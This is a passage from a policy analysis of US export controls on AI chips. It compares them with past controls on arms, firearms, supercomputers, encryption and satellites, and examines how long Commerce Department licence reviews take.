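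Some of the cases are alarming. One entry alleged that a terrorist organisation had obtained an American military vehicle in 2020, and five years later the official responsible did not remember it. Another concerned an anti-tank missile in an adversary's hands. The Pentagon's record included the serial number and listed the case as closed, but the responsible official said he had not investigated it.

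Past violations are supposed to affect future sales, yet American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to 12 countries while each was under investigation for a possible violation. GAO chose those cases to illustrate different problems, so the total doesn't represent all buyers, and an allegation alone doesn't oblige the government to stop selling. But approving sales during an investigation weakens the threat that the signed promises depend on. In mid-2026 GAO still listed all six of its recommendations to the State Department as open.

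The finding most relevant to chips is GAO's 2022 conclusion that the Pentagon's checks were not designed to discover whether a buyer was using a weapon for an unauthorised purpose. Inspectors can learn most of what they need to know about an unfired missile by checking its serial number to confirm that it is still in storage. The same check on an AI accelerator would show that it is still in its rack, but not whether an air force is using it.

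### Why chips are harder to sort

The table compares the two kinds of goods. The arms column describes major weapons, since small arms have a large civilian market.

| | Major weapons | General-purpose accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Mostly governments | Cloud companies, universities, banks, hospitals and many others |
| Units | Few enough for yearly counts of the most sensitive items | Nvidia and AMD sought to ship 3.4 million to China alone in about six months |
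| Recognition | Usually clear from the design | Soldiers and civilians use the same product |
| Resale | Requires American consent | Common, through distributors and small resellers; consent depends on the buyer and place |
| Civilian demand | Almost none | Most of the market |
| Rival suppliers | Several countries sell comparable weapons | Few, with Chinese makers far behind in volume |
| Use at a distance | The user normally has to hold the weapon | Customers routinely rent chips over a network |

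AI chips have a large civilian market, so a licence requirement delays far more harmless buyers than it would for missiles. This supports leaving the chips uncontrolled. However, a rule that applied only to military buyers would be harder to enforce for chips than for missiles, because officials cannot easily recognise a military chip. They would have only the buyer to go on, and many more buyers to examine.

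Refusing a license achieves little if the customer can buy from a rival supplier. Critics of chip controls rely heavily on this argument, but it applies at least as well to arms. A government that Washington turns down can often buy fighter jets from another country, yet Washington still requires licenses for fighter jet exports. Nvidia's customers have had fewer alternatives.

Defenders of open chip sales argue that controls create competing chips over time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export control "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). ITIF reported that analysts expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match the performance of Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70% of the cost.

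Chinese firms can match the performance of one American chip more easily than they can make enough chips. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reported that Huawei would make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, equivalent to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors were producing. FDD (2025) argued that Chinese firms need more chips, more electricity and larger buildings to reach the same performance.

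ITIF's own figures also show that China was paying for its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. Beijing set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of 204 billion in 2019. The 344 billion yuan fund of 2024 suggests the controls may have increased this spending, but they didn't start it.

### Firearms under both systems

Both civilians and soldiers buy firearms, which have been under both export control systems. In March 2020 the State Department transferred control of exports of most nonautomatic and semiautomatic guns to Commerce and kept control of fully automatic ones. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), exporters no longer had to register, pay fees or attach a purchase order, and one licence could cover several buyers. The process became stricter in one way, because the Pentagon began reviewing applications it had declined to review under the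 old system.

Gun exports rose by 7%, from $960 million in fiscal 2017–2019 to $1.03 billion in fiscal 2021–2023, after adjusting for inflation. Exports to 36 countries that the government later judged to be at high risk of diversion or misuse rose by 60%, from $63 million to $101 million. Sales to Pakistan rose from about $1 million to almost $17 million. GAO didn't show that the change of agency caused the increase, and it pointed to the war in Ukraine, the pandemic and changes in foreign gun laws as other influences.

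In 2023 an assassin killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American gun exported to Peru under a Commerce Department licence. Commerce paused many new licences that October. In May 2024 it adopted a presumption of denial for non-government buyers in 36 countries and cut licence terms from four years to one. It later revoked about 1,300 existing licences.

Under either agency, officials generally selected fewer than 2% of firearms applications for a check. Of the 36 high-risk countries, 26 had no Commerce export control officer responsible for them, so the department sometimes relied on employees whose main job was to promote American exports to do the checks. In two cases, one of these employees signed buyers up as delegates to an American gun trade show while completing checks on them.

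The Trump administration reversed nearly all of the 2024 changes to firearms licensing in September 2025. In *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with gun makers that the rules cost too much for the security they provided, and accepted that the extra applications had drawn staff away from more important ones. Both are standard arguments for narrower chip controls.

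Even so, most pistols and rifles still need an export licence for every country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule* (2025). A supporter of free trade in chips can fairly answer that a rifle is a weapon and an H200 isn't. But the firearms case shows that a large civilian market has not been enough to persuade even a sympathetic administration to drop licensing, and that a gun sold to a reseller under licence can still be used in a killing across the border.

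### The military end-use rule

The EAR already restrict exports of some ordinary goods for foreign military use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter needs a licence to send listed products to China if it knows that they are meant, even partly, for a military use or a military user. BIS presumes that it will refuse such applications.

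The definitions of military use and military user are broad. Military use includes building the product into a weapon and anything that helps to develop, produce, operate or repair one. Military users include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence bodies, and any company whose work is intended to support military uses. The rule for China covered only military uses until an amendment extended it to military users (Federal Register, 2020).

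The military end-use rule covers everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but only a list of products for China. A separate Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers all goods when the Chinese user is a military intelligence body. If BIS dropped its ordinary licence requirement for accelerators, it would have to make sure they were on the China list.

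In August 2026, BIS took this approach with certain drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), it removed national security controls from them and put them on the list of goods that still need a licence for military buyers. BIS reasoned that commercial drones were so widely available that many of the old limits no longer meaningfully improved security.

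The drone rule also has a test for military products. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that officials should consider a drone for military controls if its maker added even one minor feature for a military customer that a civilian version wouldn't have. The test is useful for drones because armies ask for such features. But armies can use ordinary accelerators as they are, so chip controls would depend almost entirely on the rule about users.

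That rule has gaps. It depends on what the exporter knows, and BIS's list of military users in China is not exhaustive, so the exporter has to judge unlisted companies for itself. The rule covers Chinese military users outside China only if they are listed. In September 2025 BIS extended its lists to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but that November it suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PRIA's *New Rules Snag Affiliates of Sanctioned Entities in Export Web* lists a 2026 notice that prolongs the suspension. Until the suspension ends, a military company's unlisted subsidiary isn't automatically covered.

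### When civilian companies supply an army

Suppose military end-use controls were the only restriction on chips, and a Shanghai cloud company ordered 500 H200s. The company has civilian customers and isn't on any restricted-party list, so the seller ships the chips without applying for a license. A year later, a naval research institute rents 50 of them. BIS could call this an illegal change of use, but it would have no license application, no list of intended customers and no license conditions to enforce. The seller would be safe from penalties as long as it hadn't known about the military use, so it would have little reason to ask how the chips would be used.

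Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, describes two ways the Chinese military can benefit from American chips. It can obtain them through distributors, though he found no sign that American companies supply it directly. It can also adopt AI models that civilian companies have trained on American chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains on Nvidia hardware, appears repeatedly in the military's procurement documents.

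Even if everyone obeyed it, a rule about military users would have trouble with models that companies train for the public and armies later adopt. The company may never have intended to support a military use, and by the time an army adopts the model, the chips have already been used to train it. The main advantage of licensing chips by destination in this case is that it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

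Huang answered that China's military wouldn't build on American technology because Washington could cut it off. "They simply can't rely on it," he said in a July 2025 interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*. He added that China already had plenty of computing capacity. The procurement documents are evidence against his first claim, although requests for chips don't prove delivery. Nvidia also had billions of dollars at stake.

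His point about capacity is stronger. Bresnick accepts that several military uses of AI, particularly recognising objects in images, don't necessarily need advanced chips. An army may also need few of them. If 1% of the chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 reached the military, it would have about 8,800. Smugglers could bring in that many under a total ban. So a military-only rule probably wouldn't keep the Chinese armed forces from getting a modest supply, but stricter rules might not either. Stricter rules are more likely to limit the training of large models, which takes many chips at once. Bresnick calls export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time.

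Supporters of narrow controls could ask cloud companies to screen for military customers. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology trade group, argues that such screening would be hard at scale and would prefer measures aimed at high-risk uses. But a measure aimed at military use has to identify military users, so her objection applies to narrow rules as much as to broad ones.

In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed another option, which was to restrict Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence users under a power that Congress had added to the 2018 act. Such a rule could perhaps reach an American cloud company that knowingly served a foreign army, without requiring a licence for every chip, but it would not reach a Chinese cloud company with Chinese staff.

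Lewis and ITIF would rely on controls over chipmaking machines to hold China back more generally. Those controls limit how many chips China can make, but unrestricted chip imports would fill much of the gap. Their policy therefore makes sense mainly if selling chips has other benefits, such as revenue for American firms or Chinese dependence on them. Bresnick doubts that sales would make China dependent. He reports that Beijing has told data centres in China to buy more than half their semiconductors from Chinese producers, while Chinese companies keep using American chips for their most demanding work. If he is right, China would buy American chips only as long as it needed them.

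## What earlier controls on computers, encryption and satellites showed

In the 1990s, American firms needed export licences for powerful computers, encryption software and commercial satellites, all of which had civilian markets and military uses. The government later loosened all three sets of controls, for reasons that only partly apply to AI chips.

### Computers: a limit that kept rising

Supercomputers were once fairly easy to control, because few existed and American firms made almost all of them. Control became harder in the 1990s as ordinary processors grew faster and users learned to link them (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, Congressional Research Service, 2006). Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP, and kept raising the rating above which exporters needed a licence.

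| Year | Licence limit in MTOPS | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries of concern |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in countries of concern |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in countries of concern |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in countries of concern |
| 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in countries of concern |
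| 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in countries of concern |

The limit doubled about once a year on average. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an exporter would have needed a licence to ship one under the 1994 limit.

The 1996 change also sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 held 50 countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there, but only above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, and they had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was military or civilian. Some critics of today's chip rules propose a similar approach that would control only military users.

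GAO reported that in 1997 exporters shipped several computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a Sun Microsystems computer that turned up at a Chinese army research institute, allegedly after a Hong Kong distributor sold it. Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The US government asked for them back, and after two years Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. According to GAO, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in 1998 and was fined $8.5 million.

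### Ten days' notice and a visit afterwards

Congress responded with the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) set out the procedure. The bureau, which later became BIS, sent each notice to the other departments within 24 hours, and they had nine days to object. If one objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence; otherwise it could ship on the eleventh day.

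This clock could not be stopped, unlike the 90-day clock for ordinary licences, so the bureau did not start it until the form was complete.

The bureau estimated that a notice took 52.5 minutes to prepare and the report after shipment another 15. Exporters filed 938 notices in roughly the first 13 months, which would have taken about 820 hours to prepare. The estimate leaves out investigating buyers and the cost of waiting, but a ten-day wait is short for export licensing.

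According to GAO, the departments let 828 of the 938 sales go ahead and required licence applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned the other 79, which in effect blocked those sales too. Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had earlier received computers without a licence. GAO took this as a sign that the notices were working, while Commerce pointed out that the nine were only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports.

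Officials therefore cleared about eight sales for each one they questioned, compared with 99 harmless orders for each risky one in the earlier chip example. But an objection meant only that officials suspected a risk. The arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecoms users because it thought the sector had close ties to the army. Tencent and Alibaba now face similar suspicion.

The law also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country. Inspectors noted the serial number, asked who could access the computer remotely, and considered whether security at the site seemed "overly strict for a commercial facility". In the first year they visited 104 of 390 computers, including 1 of the 191 in China. China refused visits to computers shipped before an agreement of June 1998. Another 82 computers were shipped after the agreement but without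 the Chinese certificate it relied on.

All 104 completed visits had favourable results. An inspection still in progress found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations, but it couldn't name a check it had dropped as a result. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 visits, some for computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

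GAO noted in 1998 that a completed visit confirmed where a computer was but not what it was computing. A wider GAO review in 2004 found that Commerce had made visits for only 428 of the 7,680 licences it approved for countries of concern in fiscal 2000 to 2002. Those licences covered many goods besides computers. Three-quarters of the officials who made the visits said they lacked training in key technologies. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the licence conditions they were supposed to follow.

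### Why the number failed

In December 2000 GAO called the whole system for controlling computer exports ineffective. The licence limit was 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already linked computers that did not need a licence into clusters that reached about 70,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, said that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance, because it depended mainly on the processor's clock speed and left out how fast data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines. TPP also leaves out these speeds, as the H20 showed.

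Officials set the limits according to what they expected companies to sell. They chose 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected 26,000-MTOPS machines to be widely available in early 2001. The rise to 190,000 was based on a forecast that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. When GAO contacted the ten in 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. In 2001, Commerce had received just 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000, and had approved 15 of them.

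Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the new figure on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Yet computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Pentagon's own military computing needs. GAO concluded that the change was premature. The State Department accepted that the justification had shortcomings but maintained that clustering had made powerful computers impossible to control. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance machine. Operating a home-made cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have automated.

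The cost to trade is also open to dispute. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the United States sold China $780 million of computers and components in 2004, about 3% of US computer exports, and licence applications for computer equipment bound for China totalled only $35 million that fiscal year. American firms also dominated the foreign market, and Japanese makers had sold none of the most powerful systems to China, Russia or India in 2001. The industry was mostly concerned with future sales, which it argued would fund research and keep rivals from catching up. These figures can't settle that argument because they show only what firms sold under the controls.

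Even so, Congress kept the law. President Clinton recommended repealing it in January 2001, but the House voted against repeal by 217 to 207 in 2003. That year the Bush administration freed general-purpose microprocessors from most licensing but still required a licence for those intended for military users in countries such as China and Russia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new measure counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it misses most of what a chip like the H100 offers for AI, and BIS had to devise TPP to measure that. Adjusted peak performance was still in use in July 2026, when the Code of Federal Regulations' *High performance computers* required exporters to file post-shipment reports on some computers.

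### Encryption: one review for each product

The United States treated strong encryption as a munition until late 1996, when the government moved commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department's list. Officials worried that encryption would keep American intelligence agencies and police from reading foreigners' messages. Key length mattered because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try.

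Commerce then loosened the rules one group of buyers at a time. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed sales to banks and financial institutions in certain countries, whatever the key length and even if the authorities could not recover the key. A December rule in the Federal Register (1998) created a licence exception for some products after a technical review of their cryptographic functions. In January 2000 the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) extended this approach to any encryption product for non-government buyers almost anywhere.

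A company submitted its product for review once and could start shipping 30 days later. A company with 1,000 foreign customers might have needed 1,000 applications under ordinary licensing, but now it needed one review. Officials learned what the product did, received reports on sales and watched some sales to foreign governments more closely, but they no longer vetted each private buyer.

The 30-day review and twice-yearly reports for encryption products became costly for companies with many products. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2010) called them particularly burdensome for large software exporters. In June 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) let companies ship most mass-market encryption products as soon as they had registered, provided they classified the products themselves and filed a report each year. Only a few categories still needed the 30-day review. According to the government's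 summary, *June 2010 Amendments to the Encryption Provisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (2010), the change would improve national security by reserving the fuller review for sensitive items.

Controls on encryption were hard to justify because programmers in any country could write strong software and copy it for free, and banks and online shops needed it. The government's reviews of encryption products may have been most useful for showing American intelligence agencies how each product worked, but the agencies had no reason to publicise that benefit, so outsiders can't easily weigh it against the cost.

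A one-time review of a chip's capabilities would not help with most sales, because officials already know what an H200 does, but it would be useful for new designs. If Nvidia had been required to submit the H20 for a 30-day review before building up stock, officials could have objected to its memory speed then. Nvidia might have avoided much of its write-off, and China would not have received chips that officials later decided to restrict. Today's laboratory tests happen too late for a designer to learn from them whether BIS will accept a chip.

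### Satellites: back to the Munitions List

Controls on commercial satellites moved in the opposite direction. In 1996 the Clinton administration had made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing commercial communications satellites, and American companies were launching some of them on Chinese rockets. In 1998 the House set up the Cox Committee after allegations that Loral and Hughes might have passed technology to China during such launches, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Congress then put satellites and their parts back on the Munitions List from March 1999, so exporters needed arms licences from the State Department.

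The controls also applied to American parts inside foreign satellites. A European manufacturer that used even one listed American component needed the US government's permission to send the finished satellite to China for launch. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, responded by marketing satellites without such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

American makers' share of the commercial satellite market fell after 1999, and the industry blamed the licensing rules. Customers disliked the delays and the risk that Washington would refuse to license a part halfway through a project. But the telecoms crash cut orders worldwide at about the same time, and European makers were improving. Operators ordered only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so a few contracts could shift the percentages a lot. Nobody knows what share American firms would have kept under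 Commerce licensing, and the argument over how many sales the rules lost them has never been settled.

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites, and less capable imaging satellites, could return to Commerce Department control without harming national security. Congress let the President move them but kept the ban on exports to China. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce in November 2014, more than 15 years after Congress had removed them from its control.

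### What applies to AI chips

AI chips resemble early supercomputers more than encryption. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, could agree to coordinate sales because so few companies made them. Advanced accelerators also come from few designers and even fewer factories, and unlike encryption software, they cannot be copied for free. But having few makers was not enough to make the computer controls last. They weakened even though American firms still dominated computer sales abroad in the late 1990s, mainly because ordinary PCs used the same processors as powerful computers.

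That has not happened with data-centre accelerators, but gaming cards could cause the same problem, since some are already powerful enough for BIS to control. As more of them pass the limit, officials will have to raise it or license goods that people buy in shops.

Clustering is also less of a loophole than it was in 2000, when anyone could buy the PCs that made up a cluster. The density test in the 2023 rule covers many of the smaller chips that a buyer might link together. A large AI cluster is much easier to find than a room of linked PCs, because it needs a building with a great deal of electricity.

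Inspectors could cover far more hardware in one trip when the chips are in large buildings. The 1997 law required a visit for every machine, which meant 390 visits in the first year. Even ten visits for each of the 21 large H200 and MI325X applications that BIS had approved by May 2026 would total only 210. But inspections failed in China in 1998 because the Chinese government refused them, and putting chips in large buildings doesn't make it more willing to admit American officials.

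As chips improve, fewer of them are needed to reach a fixed limit. A foreign data centre already needs fewer than half as many B200s as H100s to cross the November 2026 threshold, and a chip with twice the B200's score would halve the number again. BIS will have to decide whether to base the threshold on computing power or on the size of the customer. The cap on H200 exports to China, by contrast, grows with American sales.

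Leaving a limit unchanged as technology improves isn't always a mistake, and this is the main reason to doubt the comparison with computers. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, so once ordinary PCs were faster than that, restricting such machines no longer kept anyone from doing similar work. But if the aim is to keep China's total computing power behind America's, a fixed limit of 21,000 TPP becomes more restrictive as American chips improve. It works as long as China can't make or smuggle enough comparable chips, though it does much less to prevent military uses that need only modest computing.

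The satellite case is a weaker guide to lost chip sales, because European companies could already build competitive satellites in 1999. Chinese chip makers are still far behind in volume, so for at least some years foreign buyers would find American accelerators much harder to replace than Thales Alenia found American satellite parts. Longer-lasting controls would give rivals more time to catch up.

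Congress was also slow to change the computer and satellite laws once it had written them. The ban on satellite exports to China outlasted the wider satellite controls. Lawmakers are about to add limits on AI chips to the annual defence bill, the kind of law they used for computers and satellites. But the Senate's ban on the most advanced chips would expire after 18 months, which would force Congress to reconsider it.

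## How long licences take and what the wait costs

Under the 1998 procedure for computers, an exporter could ship on the eleventh day if no department objected. In 2025 BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application. That figure covers all goods, because BIS doesn't publish a separate one for AI chips. Outsiders learn about chip licensing mainly from surveys of exporters and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

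### The official averages

Licences took an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023, according to BIS's *FY 2023 Annual Report*. The average was 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

These averages also give a rough idea of how many applications were waiting at any one time. In a steady queue:

applications pending = applications per day × average days each one takes

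BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, or about 104 a day. If each took 38 days, about 3,950 would have been pending on a typical day. The table repeats this calculation for other years, with earlier figures from BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* and Export Law Blog.

| Year | Applications processed | Average days | Pending on a typical day (estimate) |
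|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 31,000 | 23 | 1,950 |
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 23 | 2,390 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 26 | 2,950 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 37 | 4,130 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 | 3,950 |
| 2024 | Not given | 60 | |
| 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 | 5,180 |

Most of the rise came before 2025. The average went up by 11 days in fiscal 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine and BIS brought in many new controls. It then rose by 22 days between fiscal 2023 and 2024, when Biden was still president, and by only 2 days in Trump's first year back. Critics of the current leadership tend to compare 2025 with 2023. Sen. Warren did so in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), in which she called the change a "stark increase". She also asked BIS for its missing report on 2024. Without that report, the only source for the 60-day average for 2024 is a single sentence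 in the 2025 report.

Firearms applications may explain some of the jump in 2024. They made up 16% of all applications in fiscal 2023, and the Commerce Department paused many new gun licences in October 2023 and rewrote the rules in May 2024. If 1,000 firearms applications had each waited an extra 200 days, they would have added about 5 days to the overall average.

The estimate for 2025 is probably too low, because the queue rule assumes that BIS decides as many applications as it receives. Bloomberg's sources suggested that it didn't, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, TTNews' reprint of Bloomberg's April 2026 investigation. Two people familiar with the data said that BIS processed roughly 25% fewer licences in 2025, while a person defending the bureau said that applications fell by 15%. If both figures are right, and BIS kept up with demand in 2024,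 it received about 34,600 applications in 2025 and its backlog grew by about 4,100. Anonymous accounts are weak evidence, but Reuters had also reported that thousands of applications were stalled by August 2025, according to Maritime Professional's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

One American official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades. The export lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that processing times were at their highest in more than 30 years, but they cited the same Reuters story, so they don't add a second source.

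### Slow cases and fast ones

The 90-day statutory limit applies to each application, so many could run far over it even though the average is 62 days, the figure BIS cites in defence of its record. If 90% of applications took 35 days and the other 10% took 305, the average would be 62 days, and about 3,000 applications a year would take ten months.

The average also covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so one that has been pending for a year doesn't count until officials decide it. If officials cleared the easy cases and set the hard ones aside, the published average would fall even as the backlog grew.

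AI chips probably have little effect on the average processing time. In fiscal 2023, 49% of the applications BIS processed were for military parts that had moved over from the State Department's list (12,328) or for firearms and related goods (6,107).

BIS's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* shows that applications referred to other departments averaged 44 days and the rest averaged 11. In fiscal 2022, applications involving China averaged about 77 days, against roughly 40 for all cases, according to testimony by Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, reported in the South China Morning Post. If China cases still took nearly twice the overall average in 2025, they would have averaged about 120 days.

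Some exporters also have to wait before they can apply for a licence. BIS is supposed to answer a company's classification request within 14 days, but it took an average of 141 days in fiscal 2022 and 201 days in fiscal 2023. This would not delay exports of the H200, whose classification is well known, but it could delay a new company with an unusual chip.

### What exporters report

The longest waits appear in the CSIS survey, which ran from January to March 2026. It asked trade compliance directors at technology firms about their average review times:

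- 56% reported more than 180 days;
- 33% reported 300 days or more;
- 22% reported a time within the statutory limit.

Firms that named China as a main market had a median of 210 days, and the others had a median of 135.

Only 31 people gave substantive answers, and the China comparison is between 20 firms and 7. CSIS recruited respondents through three trade associations that lobby on export licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. Two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% worked for companies with more than 500 employees. The survey gave each firm equal weight, whether it had two licences a year or 500. CSIS acknowledges most of these limits, and adds that China applications may take longer because they raise harder security questions.

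Still, the survey and the official average can both be right. The 31 firms mostly sell chips and chipmaking equipment, and many sell to China, so their applications are likely to be among the slow ones. Even the 135-day median for firms that don't mainly sell to China is more than twice the official average. Reviews of semiconductor goods may be slow generally, but seven firms are too few to establish that.

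The US-China Business Council, whose members trade with China, ran its own survey in July 2026. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports that 66% of companies had had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years. In the same survey, 56% recalled that comparable licences took one to three months before Trump's return. This survey also had 31 respondents, and some companies may have answered both. A company with just one delayed application counted among the 66%, even if BIS had handled all its others promptly.

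Licences for sales to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data the SIA collected from its members. Bloomberg described this as roughly double the 2023 average, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2023 one covers all goods. The person defending BIS added that chips for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If that is right, the 76 days applied to unusual sales. A German hospital, for example, doesn't need a licence to buy H200s.

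### Why reviews take longer

The number of applications can't explain the delays by itself. BIS processed about 31,000 applications in 2014, slightly more than in 2025, averaging 23 days each. Export Administration, the office that handles licensing, also had almost the same number of funded positions in fiscal 2024 (218) as in fiscal 2013 (217), according to a June 2025 GAO report.

The cases have probably become harder, because new controls on China and Russia require officials to examine more buyers and more complicated products. BIS added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023, compared with 185 in 2013. Over the same decade, annual applications per funded position rose from 114 to 174. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016 and could not show how it arrived at the staff numbers it requested from Congress. Commerce agreed to make a new plan.

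Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. The whole bureau had lost 101 people, or 19%, since 2024. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement.

Even if nobody had replaced those who left, the remaining 175 or so employees would have handled about 174 applications each in 2025, the same as in 2023, when applications took 38 days on average. Understaffing therefore doesn't explain the whole delay, although losing experienced people may matter more than one would expect from the headcount. Some exporters told CSIS that BIS lacked staff who understood semiconductors.

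**Reviews by political leaders.** Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say. Kessler's predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. BIS handled about 120 applications per working day in 2025, so at five minutes each Kessler would need ten hours a day to look at them all. A person defending the bureau said that the administration had exercised more control without causing a backlog, and called the account of Lutnick's involvement false.

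When companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved. That helps large chip makers more than small exporters he doesn't know. CSIS also found that several firms had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of their applications.

BIS began pausing new applications in February 2025 for a policy review, then lifted and reinstated the pause several times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025). Bloomberg examined photos of a licensing officer's instructions that showed a pause in March. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause, and some reportedly groaned.

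Several exporters told CSIS that their applications for China seemed to pass every review and then stop at final approval, waiting for policy guidance from BIS leaders. Such a hold would explain waits of a year or more better than a shortage of licensing officers would. It may be deliberate, since the administration has used chip sales in its trade talks with Beijing. CSIS criticises BIS for not telling applicants about these holds, so they can't plan for the delay.

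The committee that settles licensing disputes between departments reviewed 446 cases in fiscal 2022 and 614 in fiscal 2023, or 1.6% of that year's applications. Even if each dispute had added 100 days, the average wait across all applications would have risen by less than 2 days. Disputes probably affect chip applications much more than the average application.

GAO found that the system creates some unnecessary disputes. BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Officials in those departments said they had sometimes recommended denying an application only to get the missing information through the dispute process. Defense Department officials also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS said it had removed conditions from five, mostly because they repeated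 assurances the exporter had already given.

BIS blames part of the 2025 delay on the 43-day government shutdown that autumn. The bureau processed about 95 applications a day when the government was open. If reviews had stopped completely during the shutdown, the 4,600 or so applications that BIS finished in the remaining seven weeks of the year would each have taken 43 days longer, adding 6 or 7 days to the annual average. Without the shutdown, the average wait in 2025 might have been slightly shorter than in 2024, but still much longer than in 2023.

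Visits to buyers can't have had much effect, because BIS completed only 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025.

### The defence that slower is better

The Trump administration presents tighter review as an improvement. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" had ended with Trump's return. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. BIS granted 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025.

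That is a large change for listed companies, but it is weak evidence of how long anyone else waits. Spread over four years, 2,100 licences come to about 525 a year, or roughly 1.4% of all applications, and refusing them doesn't necessarily take longer than approving them.

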